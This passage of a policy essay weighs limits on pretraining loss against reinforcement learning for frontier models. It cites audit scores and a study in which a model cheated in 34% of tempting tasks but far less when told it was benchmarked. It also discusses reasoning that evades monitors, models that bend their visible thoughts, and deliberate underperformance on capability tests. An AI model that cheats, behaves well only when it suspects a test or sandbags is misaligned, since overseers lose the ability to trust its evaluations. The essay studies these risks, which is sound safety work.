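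Kaplan also argues that stronger base models learn more of the intended lesson from alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The table, with figures from 机器之心, lists the models from the weakest base model to the strongest.

| Model | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
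|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from Haiku to Fable. The probability that four models would be in exactly this order by chance is 1 in 24, but four is a very small sample.

Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect of this kind. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and describes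 it as very tentative, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2.67 for Fable 5.2 reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The audit also doesn't test the main claim. It compares different base models after similar post-training, but the objection is about developers who make up for a weaker base model with much more reinforcement learning. A better test would compare two equally capable models, one with a strong base and little reinforcement learning, and the other with a weak base and a lot of it.

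The strongest reply comes from Pachocki's earlier essay in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI tries not to reward or punish its models' written reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But because better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning, progress from pretraining may be harder to monitor than progress from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan accepts much of this. According to 机器之心, he acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat less readable and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He answers that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. On balance, he thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier.

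Pachocki partly supports Kaplan here, warning in an essay that a model whose thoughts seem well aligned can, after enough training on very hard goals, learn to bend those thoughts to reach the goals. Stronger pretraining may therefore make misbehaviour harder to see, while heavier reinforcement learning may make it more common. Neither company has published a measurement comparing the two dangers. But the objection is much weaker if developers also limit capability after training, because a company could no longer get around the rules by shifting effort to reinforcement learning.

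### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues point out that even if every company obeyed a limit on the models it trains, its researchers could still discover better ways to train them. Unused methods would pile up, and someone could leak or steal them. If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump.

Going by OpenAI's figures, if the company trained nothing better than its November 2026 model for six months while its research continued at the recent pace, its loss could then drop from 0.73 to about 0.65 in one step. That drop would skip Pachocki's whole window, so nobody would have studied a model inside it. The recent pace may itself have come from a backlog, as gw suggested, in which case OpenAI's curve already contains one such jump.

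Nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss has it slightly less, because post-training can continue. In their view, the build-up makes the limit harmful only if the damage from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would favour the limit much more if companies also limited research on pretraining methods. Such research would be far harder to check than a large training run, since researchers can test many ideas on small models.

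The build-up is also a reason to loosen the limit in small steps. A company allowed to lower its loss by 0.02 nats at a time would have to stop and test its models four times on the way from 0.73 to 0.65.

### Combining several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much people still take part in that work.

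| Measure | When a developer can first have it | Main weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Misses later gains, and is cheap to make worse |
| General capability | After post-training | Arrives late, and can hide one dangerous ability in an average |
| Ability to evade monitoring | After post-training | The model may recognise the test |
| Speed-up of AI research | Once researchers use the model | The model is already helping to build its successor |

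The last weakness is the reason for the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. At the recent rate of OpenAI's curve, 14 days correspond to about 0.006 nats. A company can easily accept such a short wait because it causes little delay, so the wait's value depends on what evaluators can find out in two weeks.

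Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models, which matter most here because a company may use its strongest model only internally. Earlier reviewers had much less access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but with that access nobody could have checked whether a company had made its loss look worse than it was.

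Developers would still have to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose each of three measures has a 70% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe one, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to stop development, the rule misses 3% of dangerous models and stops 27% of safe ones. If all three flags are required, the rule stops almost no safe models but misses 66% of dangerous ones. When missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than stopping a safe one, one flag should be enough. The one-flag rule is also harder to cheat, because a company would have to distort every measure.

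Errors in the different measures won't be fully independent, since a model that recognises tests could deliberately underperform on a capability test and also behave well when tested for evading monitoring. Loss is presumably less exposed to this problem because evaluators measure it on ordinary text before post-training. It is therefore a useful addition to the other measures, even if it is a poor limit by itself.
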